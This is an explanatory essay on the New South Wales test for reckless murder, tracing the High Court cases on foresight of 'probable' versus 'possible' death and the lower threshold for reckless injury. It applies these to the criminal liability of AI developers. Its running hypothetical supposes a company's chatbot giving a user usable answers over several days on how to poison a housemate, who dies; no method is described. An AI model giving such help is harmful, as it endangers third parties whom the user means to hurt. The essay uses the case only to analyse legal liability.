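# Probable or merely possible death: the New South Wales murder test and the liability of AI developers

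## What does the New South Wales murder test require, and why does it ask for probable death?

In New South Wales, Australia, a person can be guilty of murder without intending to kill or seriously injure anyone, if they did the act that caused the death while foreseeing that death would probably result. Lawyers call this state of mind reckless indifference to human life. Someone who foresaw death only as a possibility is not guilty of murder on this basis, but may still be guilty of manslaughter.

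In a hypothetical case, a user spends several days asking a company's AI chatbot service how to poison a housemate, and the chatbot gives usable answers. An employee who reviews flagged conversations concludes that the housemate will probably die if the answers continue, but leaves the account open, and the housemate dies. Any conclusion about this case is analysis, not settled law. A court would have to decide, among other things, whether leaving an account open can legally cause a death and whose knowledge counts as the company's. If it decided both questions against the company, the outcome would depend on whether the employee foresaw that death was likely or only that it was possible but unlikely.

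### Murder and manslaughter under section 18

Serious crimes generally combine conduct with a state of mind. In a homicide case, the conduct is an act, or sometimes a failure to act, that causes someone's death. The prosecution, which Australian lawyers call the Crown, must prove both beyond reasonable doubt, a much stricter standard than the balance of probabilities used in civil cases. In a trial for reckless murder, this standard of proof is easy to confuse with the likelihood of death that the accused must have foreseen. The jurors must have no reasonable doubt that the accused foresaw that death was probable, but the accused need not have thought it certain.

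Section 18(1)(a) of the Crimes Act 1900 (NSW) contains four routes to murder. *Murder*, a chapter of the Judicial Commission of NSW's bench book for trial judges directing juries, lists them as an intent to kill, an intent to inflict grievous bodily harm, reckless indifference to human life, and constructive murder. Grievous bodily harm means really serious physical injury, which need not be permanent or life-threatening. Constructive murder covers a killing during or immediately after a crime that carries life or 25 years in prison, or an attempt at such a crime. For this route, the Crown need not prove any specific intention to injure.

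Section 18 does not extend to people who kill themselves. The Judicial Commission cites *IL v The Queen*, a 2017 High Court of Australia decision, for this limit and for the point that prosecutors cannot avoid it by attributing the fatal act to somebody else. A prosecution over a chatbot user's suicide would therefore face an obstacle that a prosecution over the poisoning of a housemate would not.

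Every other punishable homicide is manslaughter. The Crimes Act does not set out all its forms, and as the High Court of Australia explained in *The Queen v Lavender* (2005), judges have to look for them in the common law, the rules that courts have built up case by case. Sometimes all the elements of murder are present, but provocation or a substantial impairment of the mind reduces the offender's blame. In other cases the killer lacked the state of mind required for murder but is guilty because of an unlawful and dangerous act or criminal negligence. The maximum sentence for manslaughter is 25 years, compared with life for murder.

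Lavender killed a boy through negligence. He drove a 25-ton front end loader at a sand mine near Newcastle, and in October 2001 he used it to chase four boys off the site. When they ran into thick scrub, he followed, hardly able to see where he was going, and ran over one of them, a 13-year-old. The trial judge concluded that Lavender had not thought about an obvious risk. That was no defence to manslaughter, because the jury had to compare his driving with what a reasonable person in his position would have done, and the Crown did not have to prove that he knew he was being negligent. Not having thought about the risk would have been a complete defence to reckless murder.

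### What the jurors have to find

The bench book includes a suggested direction on reckless indifference, which judges adapt to each case. The accused must personally have realised that the act would probably cause death, and the Judicial Commission describes the required awareness as "a full realisation". Jurors can seldom observe a state of mind directly, so they infer it from what the accused did and said before, during and after the act. Queensland, which added a closely similar form of murder to its criminal code in 2019, gives judges more detailed guidance on assessing the accused's state of mind. Under the Queensland Courts' *Unlawful killing* (2020), jurors may weigh the accused's age, education, social background, emotional state and sobriety, and it is not enough that the danger would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

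Next comes the thing foreseen, which must be death. An accused who believed only that someone might suffer really serious injury falls outside this form of murder. The death must also have appeared to the accused as a probable consequence or likely result of the act; the thought that it was possible will not do. (How great a chance "probable" implies is a separate problem, and no court has attached a percentage to it.)

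Finally, the accused must have foreseen that death was probable when doing the act that caused it, and gone ahead regardless. This can be hard to prove when a death follows a series of acts. The Queensland Courts give the example of a child who dies after repeated mistreatment by a carer. If the Crown relies on several acts together as the cause, the jurors must all agree on which acts those were, and the accused must have known that death was probable when doing each of them. A week of chatbot answers could present the same problem. Anything the company did before its employee understood the danger would have been done without that knowledge, so the Crown would have to identify later conduct and show that it caused the death.

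### The truck at Ayers Rock

The leading authority for the word "probable" is the High Court of Australia's *The Queen v. Douglas John Edwin Crabbe* (1985). Crabbe drove road trains, which are long trucks with several trailers. On 17 August 1983 he brought one to Ayers Rock, now Uluru, in the Northern Territory. He drank heavily that evening and was thrown out of a crowded motel bar for being a nuisance. In the early hours of 18 August he returned in his truck, with one trailer attached, and drove it through the wall into the bar. Five people died and many more were injured. Crabbe left without helping any of them.

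The judge's main address to the jury was unobjectionable, but two short additions caused problems. In the first, which the prosecutor had requested, the judge told the jurors that Crabbe could not rely on his ignorance if he had thought there might be people in the bar and had chosen not to look. About two and a half hours later, the jurors returned and asked for a full definition of murder and manslaughter. The judge gave them the usual alternatives, including knowledge that the act was likely to kill or seriously injure. He then added that Crabbe was also guilty of murder if he had foreseen the possibility that people were in the bar and had taken no available step to find out before driving in.

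The jury convicted Crabbe on all five counts. The Full Court of the Federal Court quashed the convictions by a majority and ordered a new trial. The Crown took the case to the High Court, where five judges agreed in a joint judgment that the trial judge had misdirected the jury. There was no evidence that Crabbe had deliberately avoided finding out who was inside, so the judge should not have raised wilful blindness. The talk of possibility was also likely to confuse the jurors about the state of mind they had to find. Crabbe therefore faced another trial, at which the jury would have to decide whether he had known that his act would probably cause death or grievous bodily harm.

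The Crown had tried to defend the convictions by distinguishing foresight of consequences, meaning what a truck would do to anyone in its path, from foresight of circumstances, meaning whether anyone was in its path. The judges saw no justification for this distinction in logic or principle. The single question is whether the accused knew that the actions would probably cause the harm, and the presence of people in the bar is part of that question. The same reasoning would presumably help an AI developer who knows that a set of instructions would kill if someone followed them but thinks it unlikely that anyone will, because that developer does not foresee death as probable.

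### How the High Court came to disagree, and then to agree

*Crabbe* ended an argument that had begun fourteen years earlier with the High Court of Australia's *Pemble v. The Queen* (1971). Pemble had sawn down a rifle and come up behind Josephine Crosbie, who had recently left him, as she sat on a car outside a Darwin hotel. A bullet from the rifle killed her. He said he had only wanted to frighten her, had not known the rifle was loaded, and had stumbled. The trial judge told the jury that a killing with "reckless indifference" to the consequences was murder, but barely explained the phrase. When the jurors asked what "couldn't care less" meant, the judge repeated the phrase, and they convicted Pemble half an hour later.

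The High Court substituted a verdict of manslaughter. Three of its five judges criticised the direction for failing to make clear that the accused must actually have foreseen the consequences, but they disagreed over how likely those consequences had to seem to him. Chief Justice Barwick thought it enough that the accused foresaw death or grievous bodily harm as possible, provided the possibility was more than remote, and he could see "no logical reason" for insisting on probability. Justices McTiernan and Menzies did insist on it, and the other two judges expressed no view on the question. Menzies said that a person who intentionally drops a large block of stone from a high building into a crowded street, and kills someone, might be guilty of murder, while a person who carelessly lets the block fall might be guilty of manslaughter. He thought the word "reckless" useless to a jury without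 further explanation, because it could describe both people.

The High Court of Australia considered the question again five years later in *La Fontaine v. The Queen* (1976). David La Fontaine had shot his brother Kevin in Victoria, and told the police that he had meant to shoot near Kevin to scare him. The jury had been told that murder required knowledge that death or serious injury was probable, so the court did not need to choose between probable and possible, and it upheld the murder conviction by three to two. Several judges gave their opinions anyway. Justice Stephen agreed with the view Barwick had taken in *Pemble*, while Barwick himself now declined to discuss it. Justice Mason also left the matter open, though he noted that the lower threshold had little support. Justices Gibbs and Jacobs firmly favored requiring probability.

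Gibbs was Chief Justice by 1985, when he sat in *Crabbe*. In their joint judgment, the judges counted the earlier opinions, added a line of decisions from the appeal courts of Victoria and South Australia, and declared the matter settled except where a statute provided otherwise. The court later said in *Banditt v R* that *Crabbe* had resolved the dispute in line with Gibbs's views.

### Is a foreseen death as bad as an intended one?

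The judges in *Crabbe* also thought the rule sound in principle. "Probable" means likely to happen, so a person who knows that death is a probable consequence acts expecting it. That state of mind is comparable with an intention to kill, and the law can regard that person as "just as blameworthy". The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *The history of recklessness in Victoria* calls this rationale "moral equivalency". Queensland's government relied on it again in 2019, when it wanted more people who kill children to be convicted of murder instead of manslaughter. The same thinking explains why murder once stood apart from other offences against the person. Before 1986, foresight of possible harm was enough for those offences in Victoria and comparable places, as the Commission's *The legal concept of recklessness* records.

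Justice Jacobs explained the equivalence most fully in *La Fontaine*. He wrote that a man who knows a consequence is probable believes it will happen, even if he would concede that it might not, while a man who knows it is possible but not probable believes it will not happen, even if he would concede that it might. Jacobs also described someone who sees that a death could occur but forms no opinion about how likely it is. Only the man who expects the death has the state of mind for murder. On this view, the employee in the chatbot case who thinks "she is going to die" and leaves the account open is close to a killer in the ordinary sense, but a colleague who sees the danger and never considers how likely death is is not.

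The argument that expecting a death is as bad as intending one is persuasive as a reason for treating a foreseen probable death as murder. It is less persuasive as a reason for requiring that death be probable, because it does not show that every lesser degree of foresight is less bad. Suppose a man points a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six at a stranger and pulls the trigger for a thrill. Death is unlikely, and he may well hope the gun does not fire, but few people would think him much less culpable than an intentional killer. The *Crabbe* judges seem to have seen the force of such cases, since they expressly left undecided whether it might be murder to act with the sole purpose of creating a risk of death or grievous bodily harm.

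Jacobs gave another awkward example, of a man who fires a pistol into a dark place, intending to kill. If he succeeds, he is guilty of murder, even if he thought success was very unlikely. By contrast, a surgeon who competently performs a necessary operation commits no crime even if the patient's death was probable, because the law justifies the act. Blame therefore depends on what people are trying to do and why, as well as on how likely they think a death is.

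Gibbs gave the better argument for excluding merely possible deaths in his *La Fontaine* judgment. He wrote that if awareness of a possible death were enough, the distinction between murder and manslaughter would almost disappear. A driver who speeds through a town knows that somebody could die, as does a builder who skimps on scaffolding, so under that test both could be guilty of murder if somebody did. Jacobs added that the word "murder" still carries a "connotation of dreadfulness", which he thought a useful social sanction. He argued that courts would dilute it by applying the word to people who neither intended serious harm nor did something practically equivalent. He held this view even though the death penalty, once the most pressing reason to keep the two crimes apart, had by then gone or virtually gone.

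This argument would reserve the label of murder for the worst cases. The drawback is that manslaughter must then cover both the loader driver who never noticed the danger and someone who saw a one-in-five chance of killing a person and took it for money. A judge can sentence them differently, with a maximum of 25 years, but both are convicted of the same crime. This matters a good deal for AI developers, because a company that studies its model's dangers carefully may arrive at a similar estimate, well above negligible but well short of likely.

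### Why New South Wales requires foresight of death

The common law rule in *Crabbe* covers a person who foresees that death *or grievous bodily harm* will probably result. The New South Wales rule is narrower because section 18 requires reckless indifference "to human life". In *Reg v Solomon* (1980), the state's appeal court reasoned that indifference to physical harm short of death does not fit those words. The Queensland Courts quote this reasoning and note that Chief Justice Mason and Justices Deane and Dawson endorsed it in the High Court in *Royall v The Queen* (1991).

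Parliament did not define "reckless indifference" in the Crimes Act. In *Royall*, Deane and Dawson reasoned that if the common law of murder required knowledge of a probable consequence and not just a possible one, courts should read the same requirement into a statute that used that phrase to define murder. The New South Wales test therefore takes its probability requirement from the common law and its restriction to death from the Crimes Act.

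In New South Wales, intending grievous bodily harm is enough for murder but foreseeing that it is probable is not, which is a little odd. A man who sets out to break someone's legs is guilty of murder if the victim dies, even if he never imagined that could happen. If he does not want to break the victim's legs but knows that what he is doing probably will, he is not guilty of murder if the victim dies unexpectedly, though he would be at common law. The difference comes from the wording of the section. Moral equivalence cannot explain it, because if foreseeing a probable harm is as bad as intending it, that should be true of grievous bodily harm as well as death. If a reviewer at an AI company expected a user only to maim somebody, and the victim died, any homicide the reviewer committed would be manslaughter rather than murder.

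### Why indifference is not an element

At common law, the Crown does not have to prove that the offender was indifferent to death, though the statutory phrase suggests a callous person who does not care who dies. The *Crabbe* judges said that the offender's knowledge is what counts. They adopted the definition in Stephen's *Digest of the Criminal Law*, a jurist's summary from 1877, under which knowing that death is probable is sufficient even when the killer wishes that it may not happen. In *La Fontaine*, Jacobs had required a positive and reckless indifference as well as that knowledge, but his view did not survive.

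Gibbs would have kept the words from juries in states whose legislation did not use them. "Reckless" also describes the very gross negligence that makes a killing manslaughter, and he feared that jurors would confuse the two. The *Pemble* jury's question about "couldn't care less" had shown how easily that could happen. Judges in New South Wales cannot avoid the phrase because it is in the Crimes Act, but the Judicial Commission, citing *Crabbe* and *Royall*, defines it as doing an act with foresight of the probability of death. The accused must still have gone ahead "regardless", which describes the decision to act, not coldness of feeling.

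An employee of the chatbot company who expected the housemate to die would have the state of mind for murder, even while desperately hoping that the user would lose his nerve. A manager who cared nothing for the people whom users might hurt would lack that state of mind if he had never thought any death likely.

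## How likely is "probable"?

Courts have attached no percentage to "probable", although the difference between murder and manslaughter can depend on what the word means. In the High Court of Australia's *Darkan v The Queen* (2006), four judges quoted the British judge Lord Reid, who had noticed that judges sometimes used the word for events that were more likely than not, sometimes for events "likely but not very likely to occur", and sometimes for anything more than a bare possibility. Civil courts decide disputes on the "balance of probabilities", which requires a probability of more than 50 per cent, so a juror who has heard that phrase may assume that reckless murder requires foresight of a death that was more likely than not.

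The High Court has twice refused to interpret words like "probable" as setting a 50 per cent threshold. But both times it was interpreting another state's criminal code, so neither decision settles what "probable" means in New South Wales.

### The doctor who wanted a 50 per cent line

In November 1983 a Hobart doctor named Boughey killed Begum Mahjabi Ali, who had come to live with him, by pressing on the arteries in her neck. He said they had practised this sexual technique on each other by consent, and he had not realised it was dangerous. Under Tasmania's Criminal Code, a person who kills by an unlawful act is guilty of murder if he knew, or "ought to have known", that the act was "likely to cause death". (New South Wales has no equivalent of "ought to have known" in its test for reckless murder.) The trial judge told the jurors that "likely" meant "It may not happen, but there is a good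 chance that it will", and they convicted Boughey.

In *Boughey v. The Queen* (1986), Boughey's lawyers argued before the High Court of Australia that a good chance was not enough. *Crabbe* had treated "likely" and "probable" as synonyms, and they said both words meant a chance of more than 50 per cent.

Justices Mason, Wilson and Deane disagreed. They thought that "likely", in ordinary language, conveys a substantial chance, "real and not remote", whether it is above or below 50 per cent. The layout of the Code supported them, because "likely to cause death" also appears in its definition of culpable homicide, which covers manslaughter as well as murder. If the phrase meant more likely than not, an intentional act with an obvious and substantial risk of killing could fall outside that part of the definition merely because the chance of death was slightly below 50 per cent. The three judges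 added that a criminal code should, where practicable, use words that citizens and jurors can understand, and that defining "likely" by percentages would defeat this purpose.

Chief Justice Gibbs agreed that trial judges should not talk to juries about odds-on chances or 50 per cent. But he objected to the word "chance" because it includes possibilities as well as probabilities, and he did not think adding "good", "substantial" or "real" solved this. Since the trial judge had kept returning to the word "likely", Gibbs was not satisfied that the jury had been misled, and he joined the majority in refusing Boughey permission to appeal.

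Justice Brennan would have ordered a new trial. He wrote that someone who knows there is a good chance of a death appreciates a risk, perhaps a substantial one, whereas someone who knows a death is probable expects it. He also worried that if a substantial possibility were enough for murder and a real possibility enough for manslaughter, the two crimes would differ only by an adjective, a distinction he found "too fine to grasp".

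Brennan's objection is serious because the *Crabbe* judges had justified the whole rule by saying that a person who knows death is probable acts expecting it. Few people would say they expected something they gave a 30 per cent chance. The further "likely" extends below one half, the weaker the comparison with an intentional killer. But Brennan's own position has a difficulty too. He said he was not relying on mathematical odds, yet it is hard to see how a person can expect an event while thinking it less likely than not. A test of expectation seems to lead back to the 50 per cent line that none of the five judges was willing to give a jury.

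The majority in *Boughey* left open whether a judge should ever explain common law murder using a minimum percentage or betting odds, but said that doing so would be undesirable in "many and perhaps most cases". They also said that, because a murder charge is so grave, courts should not discount the requirement that the accused knew death was probable. In their view, it would usually be enough for a judge to use the words of *Crabbe* and contrast what is probable with what is only possible. *Boughey* therefore gives "likely" the meaning "real and not remote" in two sections of the Tasmanian Code, but does not give "probable" that meaning in New South Wales.

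### The beating in the park

Gwendoline Deemal-Hall had a grievance against her former partner, Kalman Toth. In January 2003 she recruited three men to attack him in a park in Mareeba, Queensland, for $50 each that night and more the following week. Two of them kicked him and beat him with a pickaxe handle, and he died. Her lawyers said she had asked only for a "touch-up".

Queensland's Criminal Code makes people who plan or encourage one crime guilty of a different crime that an associate then commits, if the second crime was "a probable consequence" of the plan or encouragement. They need not have foreseen it. The trial judge, following the state's Court of Appeal, told the jury that a consequence was probable if there was a real possibility or a real chance of it. The jury convicted Deemal-Hall and two of the men, including Howard Darkan, of murder.

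In *Darkan*, the four judges who wrote the joint judgment set out four possible meanings of "probable". The highest was more probable than not. The second, which they chose, was a chance of less than 50/50 that was still more than a substantial or real possibility. The third was a substantial or real possibility, and the lowest was a bare possibility.

They rejected the highest meaning for three reasons. First, the Code refers to "a" probable consequence, not "the" probable consequence, so a plan may have several probable consequences that are inconsistent with one another, and these cannot all be more than 50 per cent likely. Second, these sections of the Code exist to widen criminal liability, and a 50 per cent threshold would acquit people when the danger was plain but its chance of happening was just under even. Third, Parliament could easily have written "more probable than not" but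 did not.

History supported the same conclusion. According to the 1792 edition of *Foster's Crown Law*, a man who orders his servant to give an enemy a sound beating is an accessory to murder if the enemy dies, because the death was a probable consequence of the order. In an earlier High Court case, Justice Stephen had inferred from such examples that Foster could not have used "probable" to mean more likely than not.

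The four judges had equally practical reasons for requiring more than a real possibility. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence in Queensland, and an accomplice may have been far from the killing and never thought of it. If a possible consequence were enough, accomplices would be liable for everything their associates did, since anything that happened must have been possible.

The judges admitted that the middle ground was difficult to describe. They borrowed a formula from New Zealand's Court of Appeal, under which a consequence must be probable as distinct from possible, "in the sense that it could well happen". The trial judge's direction was therefore wrong, but the convictions stood because the evidence was so strong that the error had caused no substantial miscarriage of justice.

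The new formula does not separate the grades as cleanly as the judges hoped. The trial judge in *Boughey* had described a likely event as "something that may well happen", and the majority approved those words as conveying a substantial or real chance. Twenty years later, the judges meant "could well happen" to convey more than that, but few jurors would notice any difference between the two phrases.

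Queensland's courts have nonetheless tried to distinguish "probable" from "likely". According to Queensland Judgments' *R v Hung* (2012), a note on a case about self-defence and accident, the state's Court of Appeal took "probable" to mean that something could well happen and "likely" to mean that there was a substantial chance of it. Neither had to mean more probable than not. The court also warned against weakening "likely" to cover any chance that is more than remote or speculative. In reckless murder trials, however, the Queensland Courts suggest that judges tell the jury, "By probable I mean likely." Queensland's criminal law thus treats the words as synonyms in one area and as different degrees of chance in another. This difference is understandable because the meaning of both words depends on context, but it shows that defining one by the other does little to clarify either.

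### Which of these meanings applies in New South Wales?

*Darkan* concerned liability for somebody else's crime, and the jury had to decide how probable that crime actually was. In a New South Wales trial for reckless murder, the jury instead has to decide how probable the accused thought a death was. The four judges warned against carrying meanings from one setting to another, and remarked that the court in *Crabbe* had not explained what "likely" meant.

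Section 18 takes its requirement of probability from the common law, so a decision about common law murder is a better guide to it than a decision about another state's code. Victoria's law of murder is common law, and Australia has only one common law, as Leader-Elliott (2005) pointed out in *The Law of Murder*.

The Victorian Court of Appeal considered the question in *R v Faure* (1999), a reckless murder case. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Definitions of recklessness*, the court rejected both percentages and "odds on" chances as ways of understanding probability. The Commission itself says that a probable result need not be more likely than not. If New South Wales courts take the same view, an accused who thought the odds were slightly against a death will not escape a murder conviction for that reason alone. *Faure* sets no lower limit, but "probable" still means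 more than merely possible.

Refusing to use numbers makes sense in most trials. A man who drives a truck into a crowded bar does not first estimate the chance that someone will die. The majority in *Boughey* thought that asking jurors to turn such a man's knowledge into a degree of mathematical probability would be liable to mislead them, or would "border on the unreal". Jurors would have to invent an estimate for him and compare it with a threshold that Parliament never enacted.

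The Victorian Law Reform Commission lists the vagueness of "probable" as a disadvantage of using it to define recklessness, and notes that the word may suggest a chance of more than 50 per cent even though the courts have said otherwise. Some jurors may apply a 50 per cent line without saying so, while others settle for much less, so two juries could reach different verdicts about the same state of mind. A judge can reduce this danger by explaining the word, though the explanation will also be in words rather than a percentage. In *Darkan*, the High Court rejected the argument that judges must leave "a probable consequence" unexplained, as Australian judges must with "beyond reasonable doubt".

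### Four known chances

Suppose a man presses a button once, without lawful excuse, knowing that it has a fixed chance of electrocuting a stranger in the next room. He does not want to hurt the stranger, but the stranger dies. The authorities do not give figures, so how the law would treat him at different levels of risk is partly a matter of analysis.

A defendant who knew that the chance of death was 60 per cent is guilty of murder. Death was more likely than not, which would satisfy even the test that Boughey's lawyers proposed. If he knew that the chance was much higher, the Crown might not need to prove reckless indifference at all. In *Peters*, a 1998 High Court case that was not about murder, Justice McHugh said that a person who knows a result is virtually certain intends it. However, Leader-Elliott found very little discussion in Australian cases of whether such knowledge amounts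 to intention.

If the chance of death is 1 per cent, he is not guilty of murder. He knew that the stranger could die, but nobody would call the death likely, and under *Crabbe* it is not enough to know that death is possible. He has probably committed manslaughter, because his act was unlawful and dangerous.

A 10 per cent chance should lead to the same result, though with less certainty. A prosecutor could fairly call a 10 per cent chance "real and not remote", and might win if that phrase governed common law murder. But the majority in *Boughey* used the phrase to mean "a good chance", which is an odd description of 10 per cent. It is also a stretch to say that such a death "could well happen".

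Seventeen per cent is roughly the chance that a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded will fire when someone spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. The authorities do not settle this case. The Crown does not fail merely because the chance is below one half, and some jurors would surely say that such a gun could well kill the person it is pointed at. Brennan would presumably have answered that the man with the gun appreciates a substantial risk but does not expect a death. His answer fits *Crabbe* better, since "probable" there means likely to happen, and people do not ordinarily call something likely when the odds are five to one against it. Even so, a jury that heard only the words of the test might convict, and an appeal court would have no figure from the cases to prove the jurors wrong.

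A defendant's belief about the odds matters more than the odds themselves. In May 2016 a Victorian man, Osborn, took all but one bullet out of a revolver, spun the cylinder, pointed the gun at his partner's head and shot her dead. The NZ Herald reported that he successfully claimed he had not meant to kill her because he thought the chamber was empty, and that the Court of Appeal upheld a sentence under which he could be released by 2022. A man who believes the chamber is empty does not foresee a death as probable, whatever the true odds, although he may have been grossly negligent in believing it. Osborn's case therefore does not show how a court would treat a man who knew he was taking a one-in-six chance.

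The refusal to draw a line at 50 per cent probably matters most to people who put the chance of death between 30 and 50 per cent. They cannot safely argue that the victim was more likely to survive than die, and no one can tell them in advance which figure would have been low enough.

### When the accused does have a number

The judges in *Boughey* were discussing what they called the ordinary case, in which the accused has had no occasion to consider the mathematical probability of a death, let alone calculate it. An AI developer's case may be different, because a company that tests its models and scores the danger in flagged conversations may have calculated that probability and recorded it.

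Suppose that the employee in the chatbot case must estimate the risk before deciding whether to close an account, and enters 12 per cent as the chance that the housemate will die if the answers continue. The jury would have to decide whether her number amounts to "probable", a question the courts have so far avoided. The majority in *Boughey* spoke only of many and perhaps most cases, so a judge could conceivably give a numerical direction in this one, but no authority supplies the number. It would be safer to repeat that death must have been likely and not merely possible. In *Darkan*, the High Court approved a New Zealand judge's remark that jurors may be entitled to more guidance where there is "a critical issue as to the degree of likelihood". Yet the guidance it then offered, "could well happen", would not help them decide whether 12 per cent is enough, and would help even less if the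 figure were 30 per cent.

A percentage can also measure the wrong thing. The employee might have reached her figure by estimating a 40 per cent chance that the user would really attempt the poisoning, and a 30 per cent chance that an attempt would kill. The chance of death is the product of the two, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12 per cent. A prosecutor might point to either of the larger figures and call it substantial, but *Crabbe* asks a single question about whether the accused knew that death would probably result, so the figure for death is the one that counts. The arithmetic can be surprising. If a death depends on three steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has happened, every step is likely but the chance of death is only about 34 per cent. (Risk added up over many users raises a different problem, because there each conversation may be safe while a death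 somewhere is almost certain.)

A recorded estimate may also differ from what the employee believed. She may have typed 12 per cent because the form required a number, while feeling sure that the housemate was going to die. She may have copied a score from software she did not trust. The murder test concerns what she actually foresaw, so the figure is only evidence of her state of mind, and jurors could accept or reject it. An honest range would be even harder to interpret. If she wrote that the chance was between 5 and 60 per cent and that she could not say more, she would resemble the person in Jacobs's *La Fontaine* judgment who forms no opinion about the likelihood of a death, and who in his view is not a murderer.

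Careful measurement could therefore help or hurt a developer. An employee's good-faith estimate of 20 per cent would be useful evidence that nobody thought a death likely. But a second employee, exactly as worried by the same conversation, might write "he could well do it and she could well die" instead of a percentage, and those are almost the same words the High Court used to explain what "probable" means.

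## Where is awareness of a possible death enough?

Reckless murder in New South Wales requires the accused to have foreseen that death was probable, but for the state's other offences of recklessly hurting someone, it is enough to have foreseen that harm was possible. If the housemate in the chatbot case swallowed the poison but survived with permanent kidney damage, an employee who had left the account open, thinking that harm was possible but unlikely, would have had the state of mind for recklessly causing grievous bodily harm, which carries up to ten years in prison. The same state of mind would not have been enough for murder if the housemate had died.

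Some other offences, and civil claims for negligence, require no awareness of danger. These lower thresholds matter for AI developers because a company that has warned the public about its own models can hardly deny knowing that one could contribute to a death.

### Why a possible harm is enough for reckless injury

Until 2008 the Crimes Act punished people who "maliciously" inflicted grievous bodily harm, and section 5 defined malice to include acts done "recklessly or wantonly". After *Crabbe*, defendants could argue that recklessness now meant foresight of probable harm in every offence. The NSW Court of Criminal Appeal rejected that argument in *R v Coleman* (1990). Justice Hunt reasoned that section 18 has its own list of mental states for murder, so "recklessly" in section 5 did not have to match it. When the High Court decided *Crabbe*, courts in England and most of Australia accepted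 foresight of possible harm as enough for statutory offences other than murder, and Hunt found nothing in *Crabbe* that required them to stop.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission recounts that Hunt also traced the test of possible harm to *R v Cunningham*, a 1957 English case, which had taken it from a textbook's chapter on property offences. In the same textbook, wounding required foresight of a likely result. But Hunt thought the law was by then too settled to change.

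In *Blackwell v The Queen* (2011), the same court again refused to require foresight of probable harm. By then Parliament had replaced "maliciously" with "recklessly" and "intentionally", and the Attorney General had referred to Hunt's test when commenting on the change. But the court held that the accused must have foreseen grievous bodily harm, not just a lesser injury. Parliament reversed that part of the decision in 2012. Since then, a person who causes grievous bodily harm has been guilty under section 35 even if they foresaw only actual bodily harm, which includes much less serious injuries.

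Australia's highest court, the High Court, considered this question in *Aubrey v The Queen* (2017). Michael Aubrey knew he had HIV when he had unprotected sex with the complainant in 2004, and the complainant caught the virus. A jury acquitted Aubrey of intending to transmit it but convicted him of maliciously inflicting grievous bodily harm, and he received five years in prison. He argued that the Crown had to prove he foresaw infection as probable.

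All five judges rejected this argument. The joint judgment of four of them approved *Coleman* and explained why murder is different. The comparison that *Crabbe* drew between expecting a death and intending one "does not necessarily, if at all, apply" to other statutory offences. (In summarising an older case, the judges described the murder test in section 18 as foresight of probable "serious bodily injury", which is wider than the test that New South Wales judges now give to juries.)

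The judges did not elaborate, but the penalties suggest an explanation. Intentional and reckless killers commit the same crime and face the same maximum sentence, which is a good reason to require comparable states of mind. For injuries, Parliament has created separate offences. Inflicting grievous bodily harm carries up to 25 years if done intentionally and up to ten if done recklessly, so the sentences already allow for the difference in blame.

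A test of possible harm, applied literally, would make criminals even of careful drivers and footballers, who know that someone could get hurt. The judges in *Aubrey* dealt with this by considering an act's social value when asking whether it was reckless. If the act has no social value, a jury may convict someone who foresaw only a bare possibility of harm. The judges' examples were a man who drove the handle of a hay fork into a mare for his own gratification, and a thief who tore a gas meter from its pipe and let gas escape into the room next door. If the act has some value, a jury may require that the person foresaw more than a mere possibility. The judges thought that jurors usually make this allowance through common sense, without a direction.

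The same allowance would help an AI developer that provides a useful service to millions of people and knows only that somebody might misuse it. It would help a developer much less if it kept serving one user who had spent days asking how to poison a housemate, because those answers have little social value. The murder test in *Crabbe* does not weigh social value against risk in this way, apart from the lawful justification that protects a surgeon. A person who expects to kill someone can seldom say that the risk was worth taking, but under a lower threshold a court has to consider whether it was.

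### Why Victoria still requires a probable harm

Victoria's Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in *R v Campbell* (1995), holding that a person recklessly causes serious injury only if they foresee that serious injury will probably result. The judges relied on "the spirit" of *Crabbe* and on *R v Nuri*, an earlier case about endangering life.

*Aubrey* gave Victoria's Director of Public Prosecutions a reason to challenge *Campbell*. During a street fight in Melbourne, an 18-year-old had kicked a man in the head. The man fell onto the pavement and suffered skull fractures and brain swelling. The trial judge told the jury to apply *Campbell*, and the jurors acquitted the teenager. The acquittal stood, but the Director asked the appeal courts to decide whether the judge's direction had been right.

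The High Court of Australia divided four to three in *Director of Public Prosecutions Reference No 1 of 2019* (2021). Chief Justice Kiefel and Justices Keane and Gleeson had "no doubt" that *Campbell* was wrong and would have corrected it. Justices Gageler, Gordon and Steward kept it because Parliament had since relied on it in legislation. Parliament had raised the maximum sentence for the offence from ten years to 15 in 1997, and in 2013 it had used the same element of recklessness in a new offence of causing serious injury with gross violence. Gageler, Gordon and Steward thought Parliament had chosen those penalties for people who foresaw a probable injury. Kiefel, Keane and Gleeson replied that the 1997 amendment had changed the maximum sentence but not the word "recklessly", and that nothing suggested Parliament had considered *Campbell* at all.

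Justice Edelman, who had the deciding vote, also believed that *Campbell* was wrong, and he admitted that keeping it involved "some inconsistency and lack of principle". But Victorian courts had applied it for 26 years, and he thought it could be unfair to lower the threshold for things people had already done. Four of the seven judges therefore thought *Campbell* mistaken, and even Gageler, Gordon and Steward referred to its "identified error". The decision is weak support for the idea that reckless injury ought to require foresight of probable harm, and better evidence of how hard it is to change a threshold once Parliament has set penalties around it.

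The Victorian Law Reform Commission then reviewed the question. The police and the Office of Public Prosecutions wanted the lower threshold. According to the Commission's *Are there problems with Victoria's recklessness test?*, they argued that foreseeing a probable injury is so close to intending one that prosecutors have no useful lesser charge for someone who took a serious risk with another person's safety. They also said recklessness was hard to prove.

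The prosecutors' own case review gave little support to that second complaint. It covered 300 cases finalised from 2018 to 2022, and in 179 of them at least one charge of recklessly causing serious injury had failed or not gone ahead. Difficulty proving recklessness played a part in 14 of the 179, while difficulty proving that the injury was serious enough played a part in 79. In another 43, it was unclear whether either problem had mattered. Even if recklessness was a difficulty in all 43, it would have affected fewer than a third of the 179.

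The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *The consequences of changing the recklessness test* sets out why most contributors preferred the existing test. One reason was that "possible" is too broad. Justice Kaye of the Court of Appeal had said that, without qualification, it would make people criminally liable for "ordinary everyday actions". The police and prosecutors accepted this and proposed that the accused must also have acted unreasonably. Critics answered that jurors would then be comparing the accused with a community standard, on which they might disagree, when they should be deciding what the accused foresaw.

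Greg Byrne, a criminal law policy adviser, described a police siege in which a gunman fires twice, killing one officer and seriously injuring another. Under the lower threshold, the jury would have to ask whether the gunman foresaw probable harm to the officer who died, and whether he foresaw possible harm to the officer who lived. Byrne called this "a recipe for juror confusion", but juries in New South Wales can already face that task.

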